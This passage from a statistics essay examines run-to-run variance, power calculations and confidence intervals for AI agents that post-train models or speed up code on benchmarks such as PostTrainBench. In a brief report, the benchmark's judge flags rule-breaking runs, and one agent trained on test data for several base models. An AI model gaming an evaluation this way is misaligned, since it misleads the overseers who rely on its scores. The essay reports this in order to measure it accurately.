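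In *Accelerate Bench*, total scores also vary less than scores on single tasks, though its agents speed up scientific programs rather than train models. A task's score is the percentage of running time saved, and an incorrect program gets zero. In the benchmark's first version, Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times on each of 32 tasks (768 runs). An agent's standard deviation on a single task averaged 6.9 to 13.2 points, depending on the agent, while the standard deviation of the total was 0.6 to 3.9 points.

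All 32 tasks count equally, so if their run-to-run variation is independent, the totals should vary by the single-task figure divided by √32 (about 5.7), or 1.2 to 2.3 points. Combining the eight observed values gives 2.4 points, slightly more than predicted. Shared conditions across several tasks could explain the excess. A few very noisy tasks could also explain it, because a plain average of standard deviations understates their effect on the variance.

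### Scores that jump

Liu and colleagues also judged finished programs from the benchmark's second version two more times. Ten of the 173 programs changed between correct and incorrect, mostly because their numerical errors were close to the allowed limit. Because incorrect programs score zero, a tiny difference in output can erase a program's entire score.

PostTrainBench has a similar jump where the judge flags a run for breaking the rules and the run gets the base model's score. Suppose that unflagged runs of a configuration have mean m and standard deviation s, that the judge flags a share q of all runs, and that the base model scores b. If being flagged is unrelated to how well the run would have scored, the variance becomes

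(1 − q)s² + q(1 − q)(m − b)²

The second term comes entirely from the jump to the base model's score when a run is flagged. In an invented example, unflagged runs average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the base model scores 10. If the judge flags one run in five, the variance rises from 25 to 20 + 144 = 164, and the standard deviation from 5 to about 13. Most of this spread would not reflect how well the agent trains models when it keeps to the rules.

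Resets can also hide variation. If the judge flags every run of a configuration, every run gets the same base score and the standard deviation is zero. This may have happened to Claude Opus 4.6 on HumanEval, where it had 12 runs and received eight of its 12 flags. Rank and colleagues report that it never broke the rules with SmolLM3-3B, so the eight flags fell on the nine runs with the other three base models. If each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged all three runs of two configurations and two runs of the third. The published ± of 13.1 would then combine two configurations that have no visible spread with two that may have a lot.

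Resets don't explain all of GPT-5.1 Codex Max's low function-calling scores. The agent trained on test data with three of the four base models, but the published mean and spread imply about two low runs for each base model. At least two runs must have failed for another reason, perhaps a broken training job.

### One trained model, five tests

Averaging works well in PostTrainBench because every configuration has its own agent run. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each trained model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. If the agent picks bad data or the training goes wrong, all five scores can drop together, so their average may be less steady than an average over five separate runs.

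The agent works in five rounds. In each, it has about 30 minutes to select training examples from public datasets on Hugging Face. It also chooses a few training settings and which earlier model to continue from. A fixed program then trains the model and returns its scores on a set of practice tests. The published results come from separate tests that the agent never sees. This prevents a problem in PostTrainBench, where a model can be chosen by its score on the final tests.

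Wang and colleagues repeated the process three times for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, on each of three base models. They ran a third agent, CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash, once per base model. They give standard deviations for one base model, Qwen3-4B. Most are between one and three points, but the standard deviation was 5.6 points for Claude Code's final models in mathematics and 6.9 points for Codex's in code.

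The changes the agents achieved were often no larger than the variation between runs. Among the models with the highest practice scores, those from Claude Code gained 6.9 points in code with a standard deviation of 2.0, a fairly clear improvement. In science they gained 1.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.7, which gives a standard error of about 1.5, so the average effect could easily be zero. The average effect could also easily be zero for Codex's models in code, which lost 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 6.9.

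Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether their three repeats were complete agent runs or repeated only the training, but complete runs seem somewhat more likely. They say that they followed PostTrainBench, which repeated everything, and they compare the datasets that one agent chose in different runs on the same base model, which requires more than one complete run per combination of agent and base model. A different seed would also change the practice scores after the first round, and with them the agent's later decisions, unless Wang and colleagues replayed the original selections. However, they also write that they used "three training seeds", and they count nine independent data-selection runs, one for each combination, which suggests that they repeated only the training. If so, the published figures leave out the agent's share of the variance, and the full run-to-run standard deviation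 is probably larger.

Their comparison of datasets is useful in either case because it measures the agents' choices directly. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of datasets that both used by the number that at least one used. Runs of the same agent on the same base model had an average overlap of 0.23, which would mean only seven or eight shared datasets if each run used 20. Runs of different agents had an overlap of 0.07. An agent thus has recognizable preferences, but its runs still use largely different data.

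Such differences can have large effects. In one run with Claude Opus 5, the agent trained the base model Olmo-3-7B on short mathematical solutions, and the model's mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, the agent started from the same base model and used the same training settings but longer solutions, and the score rose above its original level. This is one case from one run, but the change is several times larger than the typical standard deviation between repeats.

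### The measurements side by side

The table gives the standard deviation next to the average gain over the starting point, because a standard deviation of two points matters less when the agent gains 20 points than when it gains one. All figures are in percentage points except those for AUC.

| Study and score | Repeats | One score averages over | Standard deviation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
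| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, flight delays (AUC) | 52 | one task | 0.0107 (median) | 0.026 |
| Rank and colleagues, overall score, ten entries | 3 | 28 agent runs | 2.5 (combined) | 11.5 |
| Rank and colleagues, function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 3 | four base models, method unclear | 50.8 | 29.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, single subjects, Qwen3-4B | 3, perhaps of the training only | one trained model | 0.7 to 6.9 | −6.7 to 6.9 |
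| Liu and colleagues, total score, first version | 3 | 32 agent runs | 2.4 (combined) | 23.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, single tasks, first version | 3 | one task | 6.9 to 13.2 | 23.5 |

The rows measure different quantities (an AUC, a share of correct answers and a share of running time saved), so they can't be used to rank the tasks by how random they are. Dividing each spread by the gain only partly solves this, since the gain depends on how weak the starting point was. The agents also had very different budgets, from 40 two-minute experiments to ten hours on a GPU.

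The table also lacks a good estimate for the case that matters most to an inability argument, a single configuration in which an agent trains a language model. The two studies that trained language models repeated each configuration at most three times. The figure of about 12 points derived from PostTrainBench's overall scores assumes that all 28 configurations vary equally, and the single tests show that they don't. Neither study retrained its agents' recipes in a way that would separate the variance due to the agent from the variance due to training.

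A standard deviation gives the chance that a run will exceed a threshold only if the shape of the distribution is known. Only the flight-delay study has enough runs to show that shape. Among its runs that kept to the rules, 5% scored below 0.7220 and 5% above 0.7587. These two scores are about equally far from the median of 0.7412, which is roughly what a bell curve would give. The function-calling models that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained scored either close to 90 or close to zero, so a bell curve around their mean of 30.8 would give the wrong probability for almost any threshold.

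## How many runs are needed, and what should be repeated?

A few runs can show that an agent improves on a fixed starting point, because the starting point's score doesn't vary and the improvement is often large. Comparing two agents takes more runs, because both scores vary and the gap between them is often small. Even a rough estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation takes about 20 runs.

### Statistical power

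Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. By convention, they also accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two agents that are really equal.

Suppose evaluators run each of two agents n times, and both agents have the same run-to-run standard deviation, SD. Each average has a standard error of SD / √n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of

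SE = SD × √(2/n)

If the agents are equal, the measured difference will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time. The evaluators therefore conclude that the agents differ when the measured difference is that far from zero.

Now suppose the agents really differ by some gap. The measured difference scatters around that gap, so if the gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would miss it. Because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, the gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors for 80% of experiments to detect it:

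gap = 2.80 × SD × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per agent:

n = 2 × 2.80² × SD² / gap² ≈ 16 × SD² / gap²

Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same rule and apply it to their coding agents, where one run means one attempt at all 500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they need about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gap and 36 to detect a 1-point gap, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. For 95% power, the factor in the rule is 26 instead of 16, so detecting a 2-point gap takes about 15 runs.

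If the two agents have different standard deviations, 16 × SD² becomes 8 × (SD₁² + SD₂²). If an agent is compared with a fixed baseline, only one average varies, so the factor drops from 16 to 8.

The formula assumes that the evaluators know the standard deviation. In the flight-delay experiment, the agents improved on the starting program by about 2.7 standard deviations, so the formula with a factor of 8 gives roughly one run. But one run isn't enough to calculate a standard deviation. A t-test, which accounts for having to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs, would need four.

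It also assumes that the averages roughly follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their 12 sets of ten runs and found a clear departure in only one set, although ten runs are enough to detect only large departures. Their scores are averages over 500 problems. The scores of the function-calling models in PostTrainBench fit the assumption much less well, because they seem to fall into a high group and a low group.

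### The price of separating two agents

Claude Opus 4.6 came first in the March results of PostTrainBench with 23.2 and a standard deviation of 1.8. GPT-5.2 came third with 21.4 and a standard deviation of 2.4. To detect a true gap of 1.8 points between them, evaluators would need

n = 8 × (1.8² + 2.4²) / 1.8² ≈ 22

full runs of each agent. A full run covers all 28 configurations, so this makes 1,232 agent runs.

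Counting model fees and GPUs, a full run costs up to about $1,590 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $875 with GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 figure includes model fees that Rank and colleagues put at under $35. The 22 runs of each would cost up to $35,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $19,000 for GPT-5.2, or about $54,000 together. Three full runs of each would cost at most about $7,400. The GPU bill would be smaller for agents that stop early.

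The figure of 22 is very uncertain because both standard deviations come from just three runs each. The formula gives 14 runs for the smaller gap of 1.6 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in second place, because Gemini's three scores happened to lie close together, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The combined standard deviation of 2.5 points, estimated from all ten repeated entries, is more reliable. With it, the gap of 1.8 points requires 31 full runs of each agent, and the 95% interval for that estimate corresponds to a range of 18 to 68 runs.

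With three runs each and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a measured gap must reach 4.0 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1.8 points, only about 14% of experiments will measure one that large, and all of those experiments will overstate the true gap by a factor of more than two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes this as a general problem with low-power experiments, which miss most real effects and exaggerate those they detect.

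Much larger gaps can be detected with fewer runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 in its only full run, 13.3 points below Claude Opus 4.6. If Sonnet's scores also have a standard deviation of about 2.5, the gap is nearly four standard errors of the difference, even with one run of each model.

### How often a few runs pick the wrong agent

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had enough runs to measure how often a comparison based on only a few runs favors the weaker agent. They took pairs of agents that used the same language model, drew every possible set of three runs from each, and compared the averages. Depending on the pair, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the draws, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

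Comparing two models using a single run of each is unreliable even when the difference between them is larger. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 clearly raised the average score, but the smaller model still won 28% of the comparisons between one run of each. It won 15% with the pi scaffold and 35% with OpenCode.

They had also run a smaller experiment of the usual size, with six scaffolds, six models and three runs of each combination. For each model, they divided the gap between the best and worst scaffold averages by the typical gap between a single scaffold's best and worst runs. Six equally good scaffolds would give a ratio of about 0.9 by chance. The ratio was between 1.0 and 1.3 for four models, so those models' scaffold rankings contained little information. It was 1.9 and 3.0 for the other two, where one scaffold had used little of its computing budget and scored badly.

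The power formula gives about 21 runs with each model to detect the improvement from the larger model. Detecting the difference between the two scaffolds that differed most takes about 39 runs of each on GLM-5.3 and 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash. The numbers also depend on the test, and on the flights from 2007, detecting the improvement from the larger model would take about 82 runs with each model instead of 21.

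These numbers are probably too low for a new experiment, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the widest gaps after seeing the results. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. The 22 runs for PostTrainBench may also be too few, since the observed gap of 1.8 is only about one standard error from zero and the true gap may well be smaller.

Many runs are affordable when the task is small. At the list prices for the flight task, 113 runs of both pi and OpenCode on GLM-5.3 Flash would cost about $116.

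Jarmak describes a comparison of two configurations of an agent on five coding tasks. In a single run, one configuration led the other by 0.054 points on average, and its 0.300-point lead on one task accounted for the whole difference. After three repeats of each configuration, the average difference was 0.0035, and that task showed no difference. The trailing configuration's first run had gone badly on that task.

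### What three seeds can resolve

*MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle and counts how often they would have won a medal. It recommends repeating the evaluation with at least three seeds and reporting the mean with one standard error. A seed here means a complete repeat of the agent's work, not a training seed. At the default of 24 hours on one GPU per competition, three seeds take up to 5,400 GPU-hours.

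According to the power formula, three runs per agent can detect a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations between two agents. If the evaluators have to estimate the standard deviation from the same six runs, the gap has to be about 3.1 standard deviations.

Standard errors for the overall medal rate on the *MLE-Bench* leaderboard are mostly around one point, which with three seeds means a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Three seeds are enough to separate agents that are at least roughly four or five points apart. As of February 2026, the leading agent, Disarray, won medals in 77.8% of attempts and is clearly ahead of the next, at 62.7%. The two agents after that both scored 61.3%, so three seeds are too few to tell which of the agents in second to fourth place is best. The same calculation for PostTrainBench, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, gives a smallest detectable gap of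 about six to eight points.

Three seeds can also agree by chance. On the 22 easiest competitions, Disarray has a medal rate of 90.91% with a standard error of 0.00, because it won the same number of medals with all three seeds. A fourth seed could easily change the count by one medal, or 4.5 percentage points.

Jarmak calls three repeats a "workable minimum", which seems about right. Three repeats can show that a single result was a fluke, but they give a poor estimate of the standard deviation and are enough to rank agents reliably only when the agents' scores are far apart.

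### Agent runs or retrainings?

Evaluators who can afford nine trained models have to decide where they should come from. They can run the agent nine times, or run it fewer times and retrain each delivered recipe with new seeds. In the nested model of agent, training and scoring effects, the variance of an average over a agent runs with m trainings each, every model scored once, is

σ_A² / a + σ_T² / (a × m) + σ_S² / (a × m)

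Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points for the agent, 3 for training and 2 for scoring (invented numbers). All of the following designs produce nine scores:

| Agent runs | Trainings of each recipe | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 36/9 + 9/9 + 4/9 = 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 36/3 + 9/9 + 4/9 = 13.4 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 9 | 36/1 + 9/9 + 4/9 = 37.4 | 6.1 |

New agent runs reduce all three parts of the variance, while retraining leaves the agent's part unchanged. Retraining also makes it easy to underestimate the uncertainty. If one recipe were retrained nine times, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.6. Treating them as nine independent agent runs would give a standard error of 1.2, a fifth of the true standard error.

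Retraining is often much cheaper than another agent run, however. Let C_A be the cost of an agent run and C_T the cost of retraining its recipe once. With a budget B, the evaluators can afford a = B / (C_A + m × C_T) agent runs. Substituting this into the variance and minimising over m gives the best number of retrainings per agent run:

m = √[ (C_A / C_T) × (σ_T² / σ_A²) ]

If every retrained model is scored only once, σ_T² should include the scoring variance.

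For Claude Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench, an agent run on one configuration costs about $54, of which about $24 is model fees and up to $30 is for the GPU. Retraining the final recipe costs about $3 if it takes an hour. With the invented standard deviations, m is √(18 × 13/36), or about 2.5. But retraining barely reduces the standard error for a given budget. It would be about 2.2 whether $540 went to nine agent runs with two retrainings each or ten agent runs without retraining.

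If the standard deviation were 3 for the agent and 6 for training, the formula would give about nine retrainings. The same $540 would then pay for six or seven agent runs with nine retrainings each, and the standard error would fall from 2.2 to about 1.4. It is unknown which case is closer to reality for agents that train language models. For the flight-delay predictor, retraining changes the score too little to be worth the money.

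Retraining with the agent's recipe shows what the recipe produces on average, but an inability argument has to cover the specific model the agent delivered.

Rescoring takes even less compute and can be worthwhile on very small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) resampled scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and found that averages over one or two evaluation runs varied widely. Averages over ten runs, the minimum the paper recommends, were much steadier. In the example with nine agent runs, though, scoring every model ten times would lower the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.2, even if all the scoring noise came from the models' answers.

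### Should every task get the same number of repeats?

Results vary much more between runs on some tasks than on others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports on 432 agent configurations with five runs each. On a task called promoter-prediction, repeated runs usually gave similar results. On redshift-estimation, more than half of the completed runs missed the minimum standard, and the same configuration often met it in some runs and missed it in others. Even with five runs, the 95% interval for a configuration's average was wide.

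It can therefore help to repeat noisy tasks more often. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, has 42 tasks. Its evaluation set repeats the 23 tasks that varied most in eight earlier rounds and runs the other 19 once, for a total of 111 attempts. The overall score varied less than when every task ran three times (126 attempts). The repeated tasks don't get more weight in the score, so the extra attempts make their results more precise without changing what the score measures.

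If every attempt takes the same resources, the best number of repeats for each task is proportional to its weight in the overall score times its standard deviation. For Claude Opus 4.6, GSM8K would get almost four times as many repeats as creative writing. But if the published standard deviations are right, this allocation would reduce the variance of the overall score by only about 14%, because PostTrainBench already gives low weights to some of its noisiest tests.

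### Many tasks once, or few tasks often?

A common objection to repeated runs is that the money would be better spent on more tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, make the argument with a formula. Let σ_b² be the variance between tasks, σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same task, n the number of tasks, and T the number of attempts at each. The variance of the average score is then

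σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (n × T)

With a fixed budget of n × T attempts, only the first part depends on how the attempts are divided, so it is best to make n as large as possible. For 400 attempts, when σ_b² is five times σ_w², Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. By the same formula, 400 tasks with one attempt each would cut the standard error by almost half compared with 100 tasks.

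A ratio of five is higher than any they measured, but even at the lowest ratio in their data, about 0.4, the 100 tasks would still give a standard error 61% lower. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) likewise proves that, for altered versions of a coding problem, one run on each new version gives the most precise estimate of the average if all runs use the same amount of the budget.

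The argument is correct for an average over a large population of tasks. It applies less well to PostTrainBench, which has only 28 configurations. Once every task is in use, only more repeats can reduce the variance further, as Mustahsan and colleagues themselves point out. The argument doesn't apply to a question about one configuration. If a developer claims that an agent can't train a model to do one particular dangerous thing, running the agent once on each of 50 other tasks gives very little information about how its results vary on that one. How many failures such a claim needs is a separate calculation, which comes later.

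Adding more tasks of the same kind also can't correct for an unrepresentative benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that even with infinitely many tasks, a ranking stays uncertain if the models' relative performance depends on the benchmark or scaffold. In that case, spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helps.

### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task and average the differences. The variance of the average difference over n tasks is

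(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × Cov) / n

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two agents' scores across tasks, and Cov, the covariance, is large when both agents do well on the same tasks and badly on the same others. This is a paired comparison. It removes the variation that comes from some tasks being easier than others.

If the seven tests in PostTrainBench count equally, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by an average of 1.9 points. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives this lead a standard error of 12.2 points, because both agents' scores range from near zero on AIME to more than 50 on function calling. Pairing the scores by test reduces the standard error to 4.4 points.

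The remainder comes largely from how differently the agents score on individual tests. Claude leads by 23.4 points on function calling, while GPT-5.2 leads by 14.9 on grade-school mathematics. More repeats would shrink the part of these gaps that is run-to-run noise, but not any part that reflects real differences in strength. Even very precise averages on these seven tests therefore might not show which agent would do better on an eighth.

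Pairing doesn't reduce the number of full runs needed, which was calculated above as 22. The standard deviations in that calculation come from repeating the same 28 configurations, so they already exclude differences in difficulty between tests. The remaining variation is random within each agent's runs, and there is no natural way to match one agent's runs with the other's.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found, across many pairs of language models, that in paired comparisons the variance from repeated answers to the same question usually exceeded the variance from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

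This weakens the case for running every task once, at least for comparisons on an existing benchmark. Adding tasks would still help as much as repeating runs if both took the same resources, but someone has to write new tasks and check that they work, whereas repeats use the existing ones.

Pairing works only if both agents face the same task. Jarmak discarded a planned comparison after a review found that one side had received a modified copy of the code and the other had received the original, under the same task name. For agents that train models, the GPU, time limit, available datasets and rules should match too. Alternating the agents' runs on the same machines and days also helps, so that a change at the model provider affects both.

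### Pilot runs and early stopping

The power formula requires a standard deviation, which evaluators should estimate from a pilot experiment with the same agent and task. Jarmak repeats the advice of *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a reinforcement learning tutorial, to make at least 20 pilot runs and add a margin.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from 20 runs extends from 24% below the estimate to 46% above it. Because the formula squares the standard deviation, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about half to about twice the calculated number. A pilot of three runs is nearly useless for planning. In 22% of cases, its standard deviation will be less than half the true value, and the formula will then give less than a quarter of the runs needed.

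*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, likewise warns that using only a few seeds can make results on a noisy task look conclusive. The average width of the confidence interval across its tasks fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, the width was around 5% on some tasks but still around 30% on others, so a pilot on one task may not show how many seeds another needs.

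Twenty pilot runs of a single PostTrainBench configuration with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost up to about $1,100, and 20 full runs up to $32,000. Records of earlier runs can replace some of these runs. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) notes that any live method for directing effort to high-variance tasks needs a source of variance information fixed in advance, such as pilot estimates or historical records.

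Evaluators should also decide on the number of runs before they see the results. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each run. An evaluator who hopes for success stops after the first run if it succeeds, and otherwise makes one more run and reports the average. The reported success rate will be 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 0% a quarter of the time. That averages 62.5%, so the stopping rule adds 12.5 points even though every run is valid.

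Repeatedly testing for a difference between two agents as runs accumulate makes a false alarm more likely. If the agents are equal and evaluators test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of runs, they will find a "significant" difference at some point about 19% of the time. They can still check the results along the way if they plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced checks, using a threshold of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

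A developer trying to show that an agent can't do a task may be tempted to stop after a failed run. If the developer stops when the first run fails and otherwise makes one more, the reported success rate will average 37.5% for an agent that succeeds half the time.

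## How should an interval be computed and reported from a few runs?

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 23.2 ± 1.8 on PostTrainBench, where 1.8 is one standard deviation over three full runs. Readers may assume that the agent's long-run average almost certainly lies between 21.4 and 25.0, but a range of one standard deviation on either side of a three-run average contains the long-run average only about 77% of the time. A 95% interval from the same three runs is two and a half times as wide.

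### Averages: the t-interval

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the usual interval for their average is the t-interval:

mean ± t × SD / √n

The multiplier t depends on the number of runs. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because evaluators have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few scores. For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval extends 4.30 / √3, or 2.48, standard deviations each way. For Claude Opus 4.6 this gives 23.2 ± 4.5, or roughly 18.7 to 27.7. Using 1.96 instead would give an interval that contains the long-run average only 81% of the time.

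With only three runs, the true standard deviation behind the published 1.8 could itself be anywhere from 0.9 to 11.3.

| Runs | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for the SD | How often mean ± 1 SD contains the long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 SD | 0.45 to 32 times the estimate | 61% |
| 3 | ± 2.5 SD | 0.52 to 6.3 times | 77% |
| 5 | ± 1.2 SD | 0.60 to 2.9 times | 91% |
| 10 | ± 0.7 SD | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 99% |
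| 20 | ± 0.5 SD | 0.76 to 1.5 times | over 99.9% |

The percentages in the last column rise with the number of runs, so a "±" of one standard deviation has no fixed confidence level.

Evaluators comparing two agents should compute an interval for the difference between their average scores. Readers tend to check whether the agents' separate intervals overlap, but these can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate standard errors. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.1 ± 2.4 with Google's own scaffold, so its t-interval is 12.1 to 24.1, which overlaps a good deal with Claude's. But the interval for the difference between the two averages is about 0.1 to 10.1, which just excludes zero.

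Three full runs of PostTrainBench provide more than three overall scores, because they include 84 agent runs, three for each of the 28 configurations. Evaluators can estimate the standard deviation within each configuration and combine the 28 estimates using the benchmark's weights. This gives up to 56 degrees of freedom instead of two, which lowers the multiplier from 4.30 to as little as 2.00. The gain is smaller if a few noisy configurations account for most of the variance, and the estimate leaves out anything that shifts a full run's scores together, such as a change at the model provider. Readers can do this calculation only if the evaluators publish all 84 scores.

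The t-interval fails when scores fall into separate groups. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max on function calling (30.8 ± 50.8), it runs from about −95 to 157 on a scale from 0 to 100. A conference checklist for authors, reprinted in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. One remedy is to compute the interval on a logit scale, where 0 and 100 are infinitely far away, and then convert it back. For these three scores, the result is about 0.1 to 99.4. All of those values are possible, but the interval covers nearly the whole scale, so the three scores contain almost no information about the long-run average.

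### Pass or fail: Wilson and Clopper-Pearson

With scores like these, counting how many runs reached a threshold is more informative. About four of the agent's 12 function-calling runs did very well. The interval is then for the probability that a run reaches the threshold.

The textbook formula takes the observed share of successes, p̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for n runs. If every run fails, p̂ and the interval's width are both zero, which would mean that success is impossible, even after only five runs. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula and several alternatives on simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results, with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the reason averages of many results follow a bell curve.) Even with 100 results, the textbook 95% interval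 contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With three, the figure must be about 50%, because all three results agree half the time in this set-up and the interval then shrinks to a single point.

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by calculating the standard error from each candidate value p instead of from the observed share. It keeps every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

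The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains every success probability p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result at least as low. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success probability is before the runs, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all values as equally likely, the updated distribution after s successes in n runs is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

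| Method | 1 success in 5 runs | 5 successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | −15% to 55% | 6% to 44% |
| Wilson | 4% to 62% | 11% to 47% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 72% | 9% to 49% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 4% to 64% | 11% to 47% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. But their simulation favors the Bayesian method, because they drew the true values from the same flat distribution that it uses as its prior. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the textbook ones. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, adds the condition that the evaluator must be able to specify an appropriate prior.

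Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated this kind of comparison for samples of 15 to 100 and also chose the Wilson interval for a single success rate. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired data, where two models answer the same questions, because an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and was much faster. The choice of paired method matters for comparing two finished artifacts on one test, but hardly for comparing agent runs, which have no natural pairs. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, a limit that would exclude nearly every repeated-run result discussed so far.

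A 95% Wilson interval contains the true success probability about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some probabilities. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest coverage, about 89%, with 11 trials and a true probability of 95%. By symmetry, coverage is the same when the true probability is 5%. In that case, two successes in 11 runs give an interval that starts at 5.1%, just above the true value, and two or more successes occur in about one such experiment in ten. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider, but their coverage almost never falls below 95%. Wilson is the better choice for ordinary success rates, but when a rare success could be dangerous, the extra width of Clopper-Pearson seems worth accepting.

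For the function-calling runs, four successes in 12 give a Wilson interval of 14% to 61%. This interval is for the average chance of success across the four base models, whose individual chances may differ.

### Why the bootstrap is too narrow

The bootstrap is popular because it seems to work without a formula or the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. A computer draws a new sample from the observed scores, with repeats allowed, and calculates its average. It does this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of those averages.

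With three runs, the percentile bootstrap has only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely draws. One of them is the lowest score three times, and its probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at the bottom. The same is true at the top, so the "95% interval" always runs from the worst run to the best. If scores are symmetric around the long-run average, all three fall on the same side of it with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the interval contains the average only 75% of the time. With five runs, coverage is still only roughly 85%.

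With three runs, drawing more bootstrap resamples doesn't help, because every resample reuses the same three scores. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly all cases and strongly advises against them for samples under 100.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a version of the bootstrap for experiments with three to ten runs. The paper compares algorithms that learn to play 26 Atari games, and its method resamples the runs within each game before combining the games. This works much better than bootstrapping a single task because errors in different games partly cancel. In a test that drew small sets of runs from 200 runs of one algorithm, the intervals from three runs were still too narrow.

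Resampling three scores understates their variance by a third on average, because it measures deviations from the sample's own mean. If many tasks contribute equally, a 95% interval from three runs per task will contain the true mean about 89% of the time. Stratified resampling would therefore be tolerable for PostTrainBench's overall score, but not for a single configuration.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest replacing the mean with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores. It is less sensitive to a few extreme results and needs fewer runs than the median. But because it removes the top quarter of the scores, it is unsuitable for evaluators who want to know whether an agent can ever produce a strong model. For Claude Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench, it would probably discard most of the function-calling results, where the agent was most successful.

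### A thousand questions, one artifact

The most serious error is to treat test questions as agent runs. Suppose an agent trains one model, and the model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error from the choice of questions is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 27.2% to 32.8%. That interval is reasonable for this model's accuracy on similar questions, but it doesn't account for how much the score would change if the agent ran again and trained a different model.

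If the run-to-run standard deviation is 12 points, the rough estimate derived earlier for a PostTrainBench configuration, intervals calculated this way will contain the agent's long-run average only about 19% of the time. With 100,000 questions, the intervals would be ten times narrower and would contain that average only 2% of the time.

Now suppose the agent runs three times, and the artifacts score 18%, 30% and 42% on the 1,000 questions.

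| Method | Treats as independent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | 3,000 answers | 28.4 to 31.6 |
| Clustered standard error with 1.96 | 3 artifacts | 18.9 to 41.1 |
| t-interval over artifact scores | 3 artifacts | 0.2 to 59.8 |

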